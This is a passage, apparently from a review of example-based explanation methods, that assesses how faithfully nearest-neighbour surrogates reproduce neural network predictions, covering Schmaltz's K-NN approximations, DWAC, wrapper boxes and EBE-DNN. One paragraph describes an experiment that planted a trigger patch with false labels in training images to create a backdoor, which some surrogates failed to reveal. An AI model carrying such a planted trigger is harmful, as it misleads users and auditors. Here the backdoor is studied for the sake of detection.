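Schmaltz wants to minimise the number of words for which the two models' outputs have different signs. Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves that number unchanged. Instead, he reduces the cross-entropy loss and counts the sign mismatches on the other half of the development data after each epoch, which is one pass through the fitting data. After up to 40 epochs, he keeps the parameters from the epoch with the fewest mismatches.

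If an epoch does not give the fewest disagreements so far, he also restricts the loss to the words on which the surrogate and the network disagree. The restriction stays until the count reaches a new low or the epochs run out. Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, use the same procedure. They want the surrogate to move towards the size of the network's scores, which is useful information, but they do not want a few extreme scores to determine the fit. Dropping the words that already match removes the pressure to keep enlarging their scores.

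The surrogates are fitted without the new words' true labels, with one exception. For the network trained on word labels, Schmaltz afterwards uses word labels to adjust the threshold above which the surrogate flags a word, as he does for the network itself. That surrogate's accuracy therefore comes partly from a small amount of direct training on true labels.

The surrogate's three parameters can be fitted with very little data. For a second task, finding the words that express sentiment in film reviews, Schmaltz had only 245 development reviews, half for fitting and half for choosing the epoch. The surrogate still matched or exceeded the network's accuracy, although accuracy is a weaker test of the fit than agreement with the network would be.

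The number of neighbours, K, is not a fitted parameter, because gradient descent cannot adjust a whole number in small steps. Schmaltz tried 1, 3, 5, 8 and 25 on the network with the constraint and chose 8 by counting disagreements. Using 25 neighbours made some of the surrogates slightly closer to their networks, but he kept 8 throughout because a shorter list is easier to interpret. Using a single neighbour lowered agreement by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network.

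He reports agreement on the same half of the data that he used to choose the epoch and K, which probably makes the surrogates look slightly better than they are. The effect should be small, since he chose among a few dozen epochs and five values of K, and the comparison covers 14,867 words.

### Three ways to set the weights

Schmaltz compares the distance weights with two alternatives, keeping the rest of the formula the same. The first uses a fixed weight for each rank, learned during fitting, so the nearest neighbour always has the same weight regardless of its distance. The second gives all K neighbours the weight 1/K.

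| Weighting | Fitted parameters when K = 8 | What a reader has to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| By distance | 3 | Weights that differ for each new word, with the nearest neighbours counting most |
| Learned for each rank | 11 | One fixed list of eight weights, however near or far the neighbours are |
| Equal | 2 | All eight neighbours, including the farthest, with equal attention |

The learned weights use one fitted number for each rank, and a softmax turns the eight numbers into shares. The basic loss would allow the fifth neighbour to get more weight than the first, so Schmaltz adds terms that push each number above the next, the largest above zero and the smallest below it. These terms make up half of the combined loss. He found this version harder to train because the result was sensitive to the starting values.

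The choice of weighting hardly affected how well the surrogates followed their networks. For each of the three grammar networks, agreement differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points between the three weightings, or about 15 of the 14,867 words. No weighting was consistently best against the true labels either. Equal weights had the highest F0.5 for the basic network, at 50.5 compared with 48.1 for distance weights and 47.5 for learned ones, but learned weights had the highest for the other two networks. Once the search has selected eight neighbours, their exact distances seem to matter little on this data set.

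The main remaining reason to prefer one weighting is the reader's convenience. Equal weights are the simplest to explain, but the reader must then consider neighbours that may be much less like the input than the first. In the invented example, the third neighbour, at distance 30, would lower the total by 0.42 under equal weights instead of 0.09. The score would be 0.19, and correcting the first label would now reverse the prediction, giving −0.15. The effect of correcting a label can therefore depend on the weights, even when the neighbours are the same.

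Distance weights can also reduce the number of neighbours a reader has to check. In the example, the first two neighbours and the constant add up to 0.97. Each neighbour can contribute at most 1.5 in either direction before weighting, so the third, with its weight of 0.075, could change the total by at most 0.11. The reader can stop after two neighbours because the third cannot change the prediction. They cannot safely stop after the first, because the other two together could bring the score slightly below zero.

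Schmaltz chose distance weights as his main version because they rank the neighbours explicitly and need only one more parameter than equal weights. This preference is sensible given how close the results were, but the experiments do not show that distance weights reproduce the network better.

### More than two classes

Schmaltz and Rasooly extend the formula to any number of classes by giving each class c its own score:

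f_KNN(c) = β(c) + Σₖ wₖ · (tanh(sₖ(c)) + γ(c) · Yₖ(c))

Here sₖ(c) is the network's score for class c on neighbour k, and Yₖ(c) is +1 if that neighbour's true class is c and −1 otherwise. The surrogate predicts the class with the highest score. Each class has its own β and γ, but all classes share the same neighbours and weights, and therefore one temperature (τ in the earlier formula, called η in the paper). This gives 2C + 1 parameters for C classes.

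One of their tasks is to predict the local shape of a protein at each amino acid in its chain. There are three classes (helix, strand and other), so the surrogate has seven parameters. With two classes it would have five, two more than the 2021 version, because it computes a separate score for each class, while the 2021 version uses the sign of a single score to choose the class.

Correcting a label now changes two scores. Suppose that γ is 0.5 for every class and that the label of a neighbour with a weight of 0.3 is corrected from helix to strand. The helix score falls by 0.3 and the strand score rises by 0.3, which reduces any lead helix had over strand by 0.6. The score for "other" does not change, because the neighbour's label for that class is −1 both before and after.

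The fitting works as before, with the cross-entropy averaged over the classes. A disagreement now means that the network and the surrogate give their highest scores to different classes. Schmaltz and Rasooly found that a random tenth of the validation data was enough, or about 56,000 amino acids for the protein task, 3,500 words for grammar and 1,600 film reviews for sentiment. As in 2021, they use half of this data for fitting and the other half for choosing the epoch.

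The protein network also avoids a problem with the grammar networks, in which two words can have identical exemplar vectors but different scores. Its added layer has no ReLU or max-pooling, so the score for each class is a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers in the amino acid's exemplar vector, possibly plus a constant. Identical vectors therefore give identical scores, and the scores of two amino acids can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their vectors. This gives more reason to expect a close neighbour's score to be a good guide. However, the neighbours replace only one linear layer with 3,000 weights.

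Schmaltz and Rasooly use 25 neighbours in all of their experiments, although they note that one can choose this number, K, on the same held-out data they use for fitting. Accounting for a prediction in full means reading three times as many examples as in the 2021 version. For the protein task, these examples are positions in chains of amino acids, which few people could compare by eye.

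## How closely the approximation matches the network

On words that Schmaltz did not use for fitting, the grammar surrogates gave the same answer as their networks 94% to 97% of the time. Both models leave most words unflagged, so these rates are weaker evidence of a close match than they seem.

### Agreement on held-out words

The comparison covers 14,867 words, and the surrogates use eight neighbours and distance weights.

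| Network | Same answer | F0.5 against the network's flags | Network's F0.5 against true labels | Surrogate's F0.5 against true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 94.3% | 76.4 | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| With constraint | 96.5% | 76.9 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| With word labels | 97.0% | 75.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

The F0.5 in the third column counts the network's flags as correct and ignores words that neither model flags. It ranks the surrogates differently from the plain agreement rate. The network with word labels has the highest agreement but the lowest F0.5. This is possible because it flags the fewest words, which leaves the least room for disagreement.

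### Comparison with a constant answer

The simplest possible surrogate answers "no error" for every word. It agrees with the network on every word that the network leaves unflagged, so its agreement rate depends only on how often the network flags something. One can estimate that from the test-set scores:

share of words flagged = share of words that are errors × recall / precision

Multiplying the error rate by recall gives the share of words that the network flags correctly, and dividing by precision adds the false alarms. Errors make up 15.2% of the test words. The network with the constraint has a recall of 0.291 and a precision of 0.549, so it flags 0.152 × 0.291 / 0.549, or about 8.1%, of the test words.

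| Network | Words flagged (estimate) | Agreement of the constant answer | Agreement of the surrogate | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.7% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 51% |
| With constraint | 8.1% | 91.9% | 96.5% | 57% |
| With word labels | 6.4% | 93.6% | 97.0% | 53% |

The surrogates remove roughly half of the disagreement that a constant answer would leave. Most of this reduction comes from the nearest neighbour. A surrogate with only one neighbour removes 38%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the other seven neighbours add about ten percentage points.

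These estimates combine flagging rates from the test set with agreement rates from the held-out words. The F0.5 scores for agreement allow a check that uses the held-out words alone. If the surrogate and the network flag equally many words, precision, recall and F0.5 are equal. For the network with the constraint, 23.1% of each model's flags then have no match in the other's. The unmatched flags from both models together make up the 3.5% of words on which they disagree, so each model must flag about 7.6% of words. The same calculation gives 12.1% for the basic network and 6.2% for the one with word labels. All three are close to the test-set estimates, so the figure of one half seems sound.

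The surrogate and the network do not always flag equally many words, though. On the test set, the surrogate for the network with the constraint flagged about 23% fewer words than the network did. If the same ratio applied to the held-out words, the counts would be roughly these:

| | Surrogate flags the word | Surrogate does not |
|---|---|---|
| Network flags the word | 635 | 376 |
| Network does not | 144 | 13,712 |

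About 82% of the surrogate's flags would then match the network's, but the surrogate would reproduce only about 63% of the network's flags. The F0.5 of 76.9 partly obscures this shortfall because it gives more weight to precision. The lower figure matters more to someone who wants to know why the network flagged a particular word. For more than a third of the words the network flagged, the surrogate's weighted sum would be on the other side of zero, so its neighbours could not explain the network's decision.

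This is still a respectable result for three fitted parameters and eight examples, but the approximation does not match the network's answers in the interesting cases reliably enough to replace it.

### Accuracy on the test set

The test set shows how well the surrogates do the job of finding errors, as opposed to imitating the networks.

| Network | Network's F0.5 | Surrogate's F0.5 | Surrogate's precision | Surrogate's recall |
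|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 45.0 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 35.5 |
| With constraint | 46.6 | 48.1 | 62.1 | 25.4 |
| With word labels | 58.7 | 57.7 | 71.9 | 32.2 |

Schmaltz concludes that the surrogates are at least as effective as the networks, and treats the one-point loss in the last row as negligible. That seems fair. But the gains in the first two rows are not evidence that the surrogates are better models. For the network with the constraint, replacing the network with its surrogate raises precision from 54.9 to 62.1 and lowers recall from 29.1 to 25.4. This raises F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, but lowers F1, which weights the two equally, from 38.0 to 36.0. The basic network and its surrogate have F1 scores within half a point of each other.

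Schmaltz also tested the same pair on a larger set, which adds 2,000 correct news sentences to the learners' sentences. The network flagged 7,327 of the 92,597 words, and the surrogate flagged 5,837. Based on the precision figures, the surrogate raised about 1,250 fewer false alarms and caught about 235 fewer real errors. Averaging over neighbours plausibly explains both differences. If the network wrongly flags a word but leaves most of that word's neighbours unflagged, the weighted sum will usually be negative and the surrogate won't flag the word. The surrogate misses some unusual errors that the network correctly flags for the same reason.

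### Equal accuracy without agreement

Schmaltz and Rasooly report accuracy for their surrogates but no agreement rates. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the lowest agreement rate consistent with the two accuracies.

| Task and test data | Network | Surrogate | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, first test set (accuracy) | 77% | 77% | 54% |
| Protein structure, second test set (accuracy) | 70% | 71% | 41% |
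| Sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| Sentiment of Twitter messages (accuracy) | 78% | 79% | 57% |
| Grammar, learners' sentences and news (F0.5) | 40 | 43 | not available from F0.5 |

In the first row, both models are 77% accurate, so they could agree on anywhere from 54% to 100% of the amino acids. Each model is wrong on 23%, so if they never made a mistake on the same amino acid, they would give different answers on 46%. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree.

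Schmaltz and Rasooly write that the similar accuracies justify using the surrogates in place of the networks' outputs. The accuracies justify this for making predictions, but not for explaining the network. The surrogate uses the network's own representations and its scores for the neighbours, so the true agreement is surely well above the minimum, but the accuracies don't show how far above.

The problem arose in practice with the grammar network with word labels. On the held-out words, the network's F0.5 was 59.5 and its surrogate's was 59.4, but the two disagreed on 3.0% of the words, or about 450. The network flagged only about 900 to 950 words in total.

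A high agreement rate can also mislead, because two accurate models have to agree on most cases. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) examines this problem for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. It points out that if one model is 75% accurate and another is 95% accurate, they agree on at least 70% of cases even if they were trained independently. The remedy is to train another student in the same way from a different teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general accuracy and not from successful imitation.

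The same control would work for nearest-neighbour surrogates. Researchers would train a second network from a different random start, fit a surrogate to it, and measure how often that surrogate agrees with the first network. For the film reviews, any two models with 93% accuracy agree on at least 86% of cases, so an agreement rate of 90% would mean little without this control. The published results for Schmaltz's surrogates do not include it.

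*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the network. Its surrogates sum over the whole training set instead of a few neighbours, and each training example contributes its similarity to the input multiplied by a learned weight. The paper compared six measures of similarity. Some use the network's representations of the two inputs, and others use gradients, which describe how each output would change if the network's parameters changed slightly.

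One of Engel and colleagues' networks was a version of BERT that judges whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. All six surrogates came within 0.6 percentage points of its accuracy of 83.4%. The researchers then compared how each surrogate and the network ranked the test sentences by the probability of the correct answer. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from about 0.5 to 0.81. Ignoring ties, the worst surrogate therefore put about 75% of sentence pairs in the same order as the network and the best about 90%, although their accuracies were almost the same.

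Engel and colleagues also measured how far each surrogate shared the network's mistakes, and this nearly reversed the ranking. The surrogate that compared only final-layer representations had a tau of 0.52 but the highest score for shared mistakes, 0.91. The surrogate with the best tau scored 0.67 for shared mistakes. The most faithful surrogate therefore depends on whether one wants to match the network's answers or its degrees of confidence. Schmaltz aims only to match the answers, so a poor rank correlation would not count against his surrogates by his own standard, but it would matter to a reader who uses the size of a surrogate's score to judge how confident the network was.

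### Where the disagreements fall

An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, although some matter more than others. If the network gives a word a score of +0.1 and the surrogate gives it −0.1, they differ over a word that the network barely flagged. If the network gives it +16 and the surrogate still gives it −0.1, the surrogate has failed to reproduce one of the network's strongest decisions.

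Schmaltz and Rasooly call it a key insight that the surrogates reproduce the vast majority of the network's predictions, and that the mismatches tend to fall in groups of cases where the network is itself unreliable. This is a sensible criterion, because if disagreements were confined to borderline cases, a reader could rely on the surrogate for all the others. Schmaltz and Rasooly give no figures for the claim, so the main evidence is a set of graphs in the 2021 paper.

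For these graphs, Schmaltz took the held-out words that each surrogate flagged and gradually raised the minimum score for keeping a word. As the minimum rose, the surrogate's F0.5 improved against both the network's flags and the true labels. He did the same for unflagged words, moving the threshold further below zero, and both agreement with the network and accuracy rose. This held for all three grammar networks. A surrogate's score is near zero when the neighbours disagree, so disagreement among neighbours is a sign that the surrogate may differ from the network and that its answer may be wrong.

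However, the graphs sort the words by the surrogate's score, while the criterion is about the network's confidence. If the network scored a word +16 and the surrogate scored it −0.1, the graphs would show it as a low-confidence disagreement. A direct test would sort the words by the network's score and count the disagreements in each range. The criterion would be met if nearly all the disagreements had network scores close to zero.

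Using the network's mistakes as evidence also has a problem. In a yes-or-no task, the two models are either both right or both wrong when they agree, and exactly one is right when they disagree. If their overall accuracies are equal, each must be right on exactly half of the disagreements. For example, if the network and the surrogate for film reviews, both 93% accurate, disagreed on 20 of the 488 test reviews, the network would be right on about 10 of them. Its accuracy on the disagreements would be about 50%, far below its overall 93%.

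But this would be equally true of any other classifier with 93% accuracy, including one trained separately on different reviews. The network will always look unreliable on cases where an equally accurate model disagrees with it. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not show that the surrogate closely approximates this particular network.

An experiment by Engel and colleagues shows that disagreements can also occur well outside borderline cases. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training photographs and gave those photographs a false label, so that the network learned to produce that label when the square was present. On ordinary test photographs, the surrogate that compared final-layer representations was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. On photographs with the square, where the planted label counts as the right answer, it was 81 points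 less accurate. The network must have produced the planted label for at least 81% of these photographs, so the surrogate mostly failed to reproduce a regular behaviour of the network. The four surrogates that compared gradients stayed within 1.3 points of the network.

That surrogate was not a K-NN, and its weights were fit to the training labels instead of the network's outputs, so Schmaltz's surrogates may not fail in the same way. The result still shows that an average over ordinary test data can miss a large failure on a particular kind of input. A planted trigger is also something an auditor would hope to find.

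When the surrogate is in use, the program still has to run the network to obtain the representation, so it can compare the surrogate's answer with the network's for each word and tell the reader when they differ. This comparison needs no true labels, and a disagreement is a possible reason for the program to abstain.

### What fidelity leaves unshown

A surrogate that closely matches its network may still perform poorly on the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested this with linear surrogates for networks that predict a quantity, such as a price. He used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

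For a network that predicted people's medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs 0.78. So the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than the directly fitted linear model. Eshbaugh attributes this to the surrogate missing the part of the network's behaviour that gives the network its advantage over a linear model.

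The gap of 0.11 between the two linear models is oddly large, though. If both models were fitted and scored on the same data, the gap would equal the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove, and the network's entire error is only 0.13. Either this network had a large, easily corrected fault, or differences between the fitting and scoring data affected the result. A better-trained network might show a much smaller gap.

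In his second example, which does not depend on that comparison, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the top 10% as well. The surrogate followed the network about equally well in both groups, with an R² of about 0.65, but its accuracy relative to the network changed. In the middle group, the surrogate was clearly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.72 compared with the network's 0.52. In the top group, it was somewhat more accurate, with a typical error of 0.84 compared with 0.93.

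A nearest-neighbour surrogate can also depart from its network because it has access to true labels through its neighbours. For example, on the combined test set of learners' sentences and news, the network with the constraint had an F0.5 of 25.8, and its surrogate had 27.0. After Schmaltz added 50,000 news sentences to the support set, the surrogate's F0.5 rose to 46.3. The network had not changed, so nearly all of this improvement must come from answers that differ from the network's. The published precision and recall imply that the improved surrogate flagged only about 2,100 words, against the network's 7,327, so it can have reproduced at most 29% of the network's flags.

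The improved surrogate is better for someone who wants a grammar checker, but worse than the original for someone who wants to understand the network. Judging the two by F0.5 would give the opposite impression about how well they explain the network, because the improved surrogate scores higher.

High fidelity also does not guarantee a unique explanation. Engel and colleagues built surrogates in which each prediction came from a great many small contributions, with no small group of training examples dominating. They warn that showing only the top few examples could mislead people. Schmaltz's surrogates reproduce most of a network's answers from eight examples. These findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks are different, but they suggest that two surrogates could match the same network about equally well while one attributes a prediction to eight sentences and the other to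 thousands.

### Other groups and newer models

Other researchers have found that nearest neighbours can follow a network closely. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and Chaudhuri's single nearest neighbour agreed with the network 88.1% of the time. This is lower than any of the grammar figures, but CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant answer would agree with the network only about 10% of the time. Their method, which has no fitted parameters, therefore removed about 87% of the disagreement that a constant answer would leave, compared with about half for the grammar surrogates. Kenny and Keane's results on image networks were higher still, although they had removed the training cases that the network misclassified.

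These experiments support the general idea, but they are not replications, because they use image networks and none of them fits a weighted sum of neighbours' labels and network scores to a network's output. All the agreement rates for that formula come from one data set of learners' English in Schmaltz's 2021 paper. That paper also applies the formula to words that express sentiment in film reviews, but for those it reports only scores against the true labels. The 2022 paper by Schmaltz and Rasooly adds protein structure and the sentiment of whole documents, also without agreement rates. No independent group appears to have repeated either study.

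No surrogate can be expected to agree perfectly with the network it approximates. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports experiments in which a student network learns from a teacher of the same design, and even there the student's answers never matched the teacher's completely on test data. The K-NN has only three parameters with which to imitate its teacher, compared with a student's millions, but it starts from the teacher's own representation, which makes its task much easier.

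The language results also date from the period of BERT, which is small by current standards. There appear to be no published agreement rates of this kind for language models from 2025 or 2026. A larger model is not necessarily harder to approximate, because the surrogate replaces only the last steps of the computation, however many layers come before them. The closeness of the match depends on whether inputs that receive the same answer lie near each other in the layer being searched. Checking this for a newer model would require a labelled support set and a few thousand further examples, which need not be labelled.

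## Predicting directly from the neighbours' labels

When a surrogate and its network disagree, the surrogate's neighbours cannot explain the network's answer. A program can avoid this problem by predicting from the labels of nearby training examples instead of imitating the network. It keeps the network's representation but discards its output layer. The neighbours then explain every prediction exactly, because the output is a sum of their labels.

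However, that explanation applies only to the new predictor. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and a K-NN built on the network's representation rejects it too. The neighbours explain the K-NN's output, but the network used its own output layer and may have reached the same result in a different way. If the bank wants exact explanations, it has to base its decisions on the K-NN. The K-NN therefore needs to be about as accurate as the network, and its explanations need to be short enough to read.

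### Training a network to predict by averaging

Card and colleagues build the averaging into the network from the start. Their Deep Weighted Averaging Classifier (DWAC) computes a list of numbers h for the input and compares it with the list hᵢ of every training example:

P(class c) = Σᵢ [yᵢ = c] · wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²)

The square bracket equals 1 if example i has label c and 0 otherwise, and ‖h − hᵢ‖ is the Euclidean distance. The formula is the Nadaraya-Watson average over the whole training set. The rate at which the weight falls with distance is fixed, because the network can learn to spread its representations out or draw them together.

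During training, the network predicts the label of each example in a small batch from the labels of the others in that batch. Averaging over the whole training set would be too slow, since all the representations would have to be recomputed after each update. The loss compares each prediction with the true label, which pulls examples with the same label closer together. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than for an ordinary network.

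Card and colleagues compared DWACs with ordinary networks of the same size on nine data sets of images, texts and tables. The DWAC was less accurate on all nine, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on eight of them and by 1.4 points on Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from data about the land. They call the results indistinguishable except on Covertype. Losses on all nine data sets are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but an exact explanation is worth a loss of 0.3 points.

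The reader sees the nearest training examples with their labels and weights. One test question from the programming site Stack Overflow was "save data from editable division", labelled Ajax. Its nearest training example was "Pass data from workspace to a function", labelled Matlab. A reader can see that the two questions share little beyond the word "data".

*A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) uses almost the same formula for images, but the weight before normalisation is exp(−distance/τ), with τ set to 1. Schmaltz's distance weights have the same form, but Wang and Sabuncu's multiply only the labels. In most of their experiments, the network learns by predicting each training image's label from ten randomly chosen labelled images.

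After training, the user can choose any support set. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-18 network with an ordinary output layer and with two support sets. The smaller set has one real image per class, chosen because its representation is closest to the class average.

| Data set | Ordinary output layer | All training images | One image per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 26.9% | 27.6% | 27.8% |
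| Birds | 49.8% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| Dogs | 37.4% | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| Flowers | 47.0% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Aircraft | 49.4% | 39.9% | 40.0% |

The errors are high partly because the networks started from random parameters and most of these training sets are small. The two kinds of network also had different learning rates and lengths of training, so the output layer may not explain all of the improvement on aircraft. On a much larger set of 500,000 photographs of 10,000 species, the error was 43.7% with the ordinary layer and 42.5% with ten cluster centres per species as the support set.

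Wang and Sabuncu also found that the averaged probabilities were often better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual share of correct answers. On birds, the average gap was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 20.2 for the ordinary network. But rescaling the ordinary network's scores by a single fitted number, which requires no neighbours, reduced its gap to 2.7 points.

### Support influence

Wang and Sabuncu define the support influence of a stored example as the increase in the loss when one deletes that example from the support set. Let f be the probability of the input's true label and w the weight of the deleted example. After the deletion, the other weights add up to only 1 − w, so the program divides them by 1 − w. The probability of the true label becomes (f − w)/(1 − w) if the deleted example had that label, and f/(1 − w) if it had another. The loss is the negative logarithm of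 this probability, which gives:

- support influence = log[f(1 − w)/(f − w)] for an example with the true label
- support influence = log(1 − w) for an example with any other label

Suppose f is 0.6 and w is 0.2. Deleting an example with the true label lowers the probability to 0.5, so its support influence is +0.18. Deleting one with a different label raises the probability to 0.75, so its support influence is −0.22. Wang and Sabuncu call examples with high values helpful and those with low values harmful.

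In one case, the network misclassified a daisy and gave the most weight to sunflowers. The most helpful images were daisies of other colours, and the sunflowers were the most harmful. This suggests the network relied too much on colour and shape.

The measure requires the true label, so it is useful for investigating known mistakes but not for explaining a prediction on a new image. It also adds little to the weights, because Wang and Sabuncu prove that sorting by support influence is the same as sorting by weight within the correct class and within the incorrect ones. Despite its name, the measure does not capture the effect of removing an example and retraining, because the network's parameters stay the same.

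### Replacing the output layer of a trained network

Training a network to predict by averaging labels also changes its representation. Wang and Sabuncu found that an image's ten nearest neighbours shared its label more often in their network than in the ordinary one. Someone who already has a trained network and wants to keep its representation can replace only the output layer.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a language model for a task in the usual way, then take its representation of each training text from just before the output layer. They fit a simple classifier, the wrapper box, to these representations. In the K-NN version, the five nearest training texts vote with equal weight:

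prediction = the most common label among y₁, …, y₅

The K-NN needs no training beyond storing the representations and labels. Su and colleagues state that wrapper boxes are not meant to approximate the original network and can give different answers.

They tested three networks on two tasks. The ToxiGen task is to recognise toxic statements, and it has 6,980 training examples. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and it has about 549,000.

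| Network | ToxiGen, network | ToxiGen, K-NN | e-SNLI, network | e-SNLI, K-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 80.9% | 81.6% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 83.7% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% |

None of these differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. With DeBERTa's representation, the K-NN found 68% of the toxic statements, compared with 74% for the network, but its precision was higher, at 75% compared with 70%. Schmaltz's surrogate for the network with the constraint also had lower recall and higher precision than the network it approximated. A moderator who cares most about missed toxic statements would probably prefer the original network.

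The K-NN does so well because the network's training has already separated most of the texts by label, as another wrapper box shows. This one divides the training texts into two or three clusters and gives each new text the majority label of the nearest cluster. Even this crude method was at most one point less accurate than the network on ToxiGen and at most 2.8 points less accurate on e-SNLI. With DeBERTa, one ToxiGen cluster contained 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other contained 1,671 toxic and 129 benign.

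Su and colleagues also tried four large language models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. On ToxiGen, the K-NN was 77% to 82% accurate, while the models were 56% to 72% accurate when asked directly. On e-SNLI, the K-NN was 66% to 80% accurate and the models 48% to 71%. The comparison favours the K-NN, which had thousands of labelled examples, while the models answered without any. The published scores also imply that always answering "benign" would be right about 70% of the time on ToxiGen.

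The neighbours are also less informative here. Using the language models' representations directly could make the wrapper boxes much less accurate, so Su and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and measured distances between its output scores. On a two-class task, this means comparing statements by a single number, so neighbouring statements may be about completely different things.

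### Choosing an earlier layer

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, take a similar approach to images but allow the representation to come from any layer. Their method, EBE-DNN, also uses an equal vote:

prediction = the most common label among the k nearest training images at layer l

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, froze it, and tried the K-NN on each of its 20 convolutional layers, using cosine distance. The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. On CIFAR-10, the K-NN was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but much worse at layer 15. On the two easier data sets, the middle layers did best and sometimes beat the network. They recommend ten neighbours as a compromise between accuracy and a short explanation. Because they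 compared all the layers on test images, the best accuracies are probably slightly too high.

The images retrieved for a photograph of a blue car change from layer to layer. The first few layers return images with similar colours and textures, whatever the objects are. The middle layers return cars with similar fronts, headlights and visible wheels. The last layers return vehicles that may look quite unlike the original. Layer 14 returns the clearest set of ten cars, but it is not one of the two layers that Dong and colleagues single out for accuracy, so the layer with the most convincing images may not be the one that predicts most accurately.

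Dong and colleagues describe EBE-DNN as a way of emulating the network's predictions, but they compare accuracies and don't report how often the two models agree. The ten pictures explain the vote exactly, but we can only guess whether the network itself relies on headlights or wheels, because photographs of similar cars share many other features.

Neighbour-based classifiers don't always match the accuracy of ordinary ones either. *GraphNNK* (2026) applies a related method to graphs, which are networks of connected points. With the representation from the end of training, its neighbour-based classifier generally did worse than the ordinary one.

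### Removing examples until the decision changes

When a decision can be explained exactly in terms of examples, we can ask which examples would have to be removed to change it. Someone contesting the decision might want to know this, especially if some of the training labels are doubtful. Su and colleagues answer this question for the K-NN by deleting the nearest example with the predicted label, retaking the vote among the five nearest remaining examples, and repeating until the result changes.

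This always works eventually, so the method guarantees the reported success rate of 100%. The median number of deletions is more informative. With DeBERTa's representation, it was 211 on ToxiGen, or 3% of the training set, and 77.5 on e-SNLI. The medians for the version with clusters were much higher, at 6,377 on ToxiGen and 140,523 on e-SNLI, because most of a cluster must be deleted before its majority changes.

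In a two-class task, the vote changes once three of the five nearest examples have the other label. At that point, at most two examples with the predicted label can be closer than the third opposing example. If it takes 211 deletions to change the vote, the input originally had 213 examples with the predicted label closer than the third opposing one. The number of deletions therefore measures how far the input lies inside a region dominated by one label.

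Su and colleagues compared this with an earlier method by Yang, Jain and Wallace for logistic regression. The earlier method found a set of examples whose removal changed the decision in about 27% of cases on ToxiGen and fewer than 1% on e-SNLI. The comparison favours the K-NN, because its predictions are much easier to change by deleting a few hundred examples and take much less computation to recalculate.

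Su and colleagues did not retrain DeBERTa after the deletions, so the 211 texts explain only the K-NN's decision. DeBERTa had learned its representation from all the training texts, including the deleted ones.

### How many examples a person has to read

The K-NN wrapper box and EBE-DNN use five or ten examples per prediction, so a person can read all of them. A DWAC uses the entire training set. Card and colleagues therefore measured how often the nearest few examples alone give the same label as the full sum:

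| Data set | Nearest 1 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews, one to five stars | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack Overflow questions, 20 topics | 81% | 85% | 89% |
| Covertype | 76% | 77% | 83% |

On Fashion MNIST, ten images are nearly always enough to reproduce the full model's label. On Covertype, the label from ten examples differs from the full model's in 23% of cases, and the label from 100 examples still differs in 17%. The more distant examples each have little weight, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, so together they can change the label.

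The ten nearest images can give the right label while holding very little of the total weight, so the 98% does not mean that they account for 98% of the prediction. Fashion MNIST has about 5,400 training images per class after Card and colleagues set some aside for validation. Suppose a new photograph of a T-shirt is about equally far from all 5,400 T-shirts and very far from everything else. Each T-shirt has a weight of about 1/5,400, so the ten nearest together have about 0.2% of the total. They give the right label because they are typical of the rest. To be certain that the remaining images could not reverse the prediction, a reader would have to check over 2,700 T-shirts, which together hold more than half of the total weight. Real distances vary more than this, but Card and colleagues report that most test cases required a substantial proportion of the nearest training examples before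 the label was certain.

The explanation is exact only if it lists every example, and nobody can read thousands of examples for each prediction. A program could summarise them by reporting that 97% of the weight belongs to T-shirts, but that is just a class probability, which an ordinary network already provides.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measure this length with perplexity, which is a kind of effective number of examples:

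perplexity = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ)

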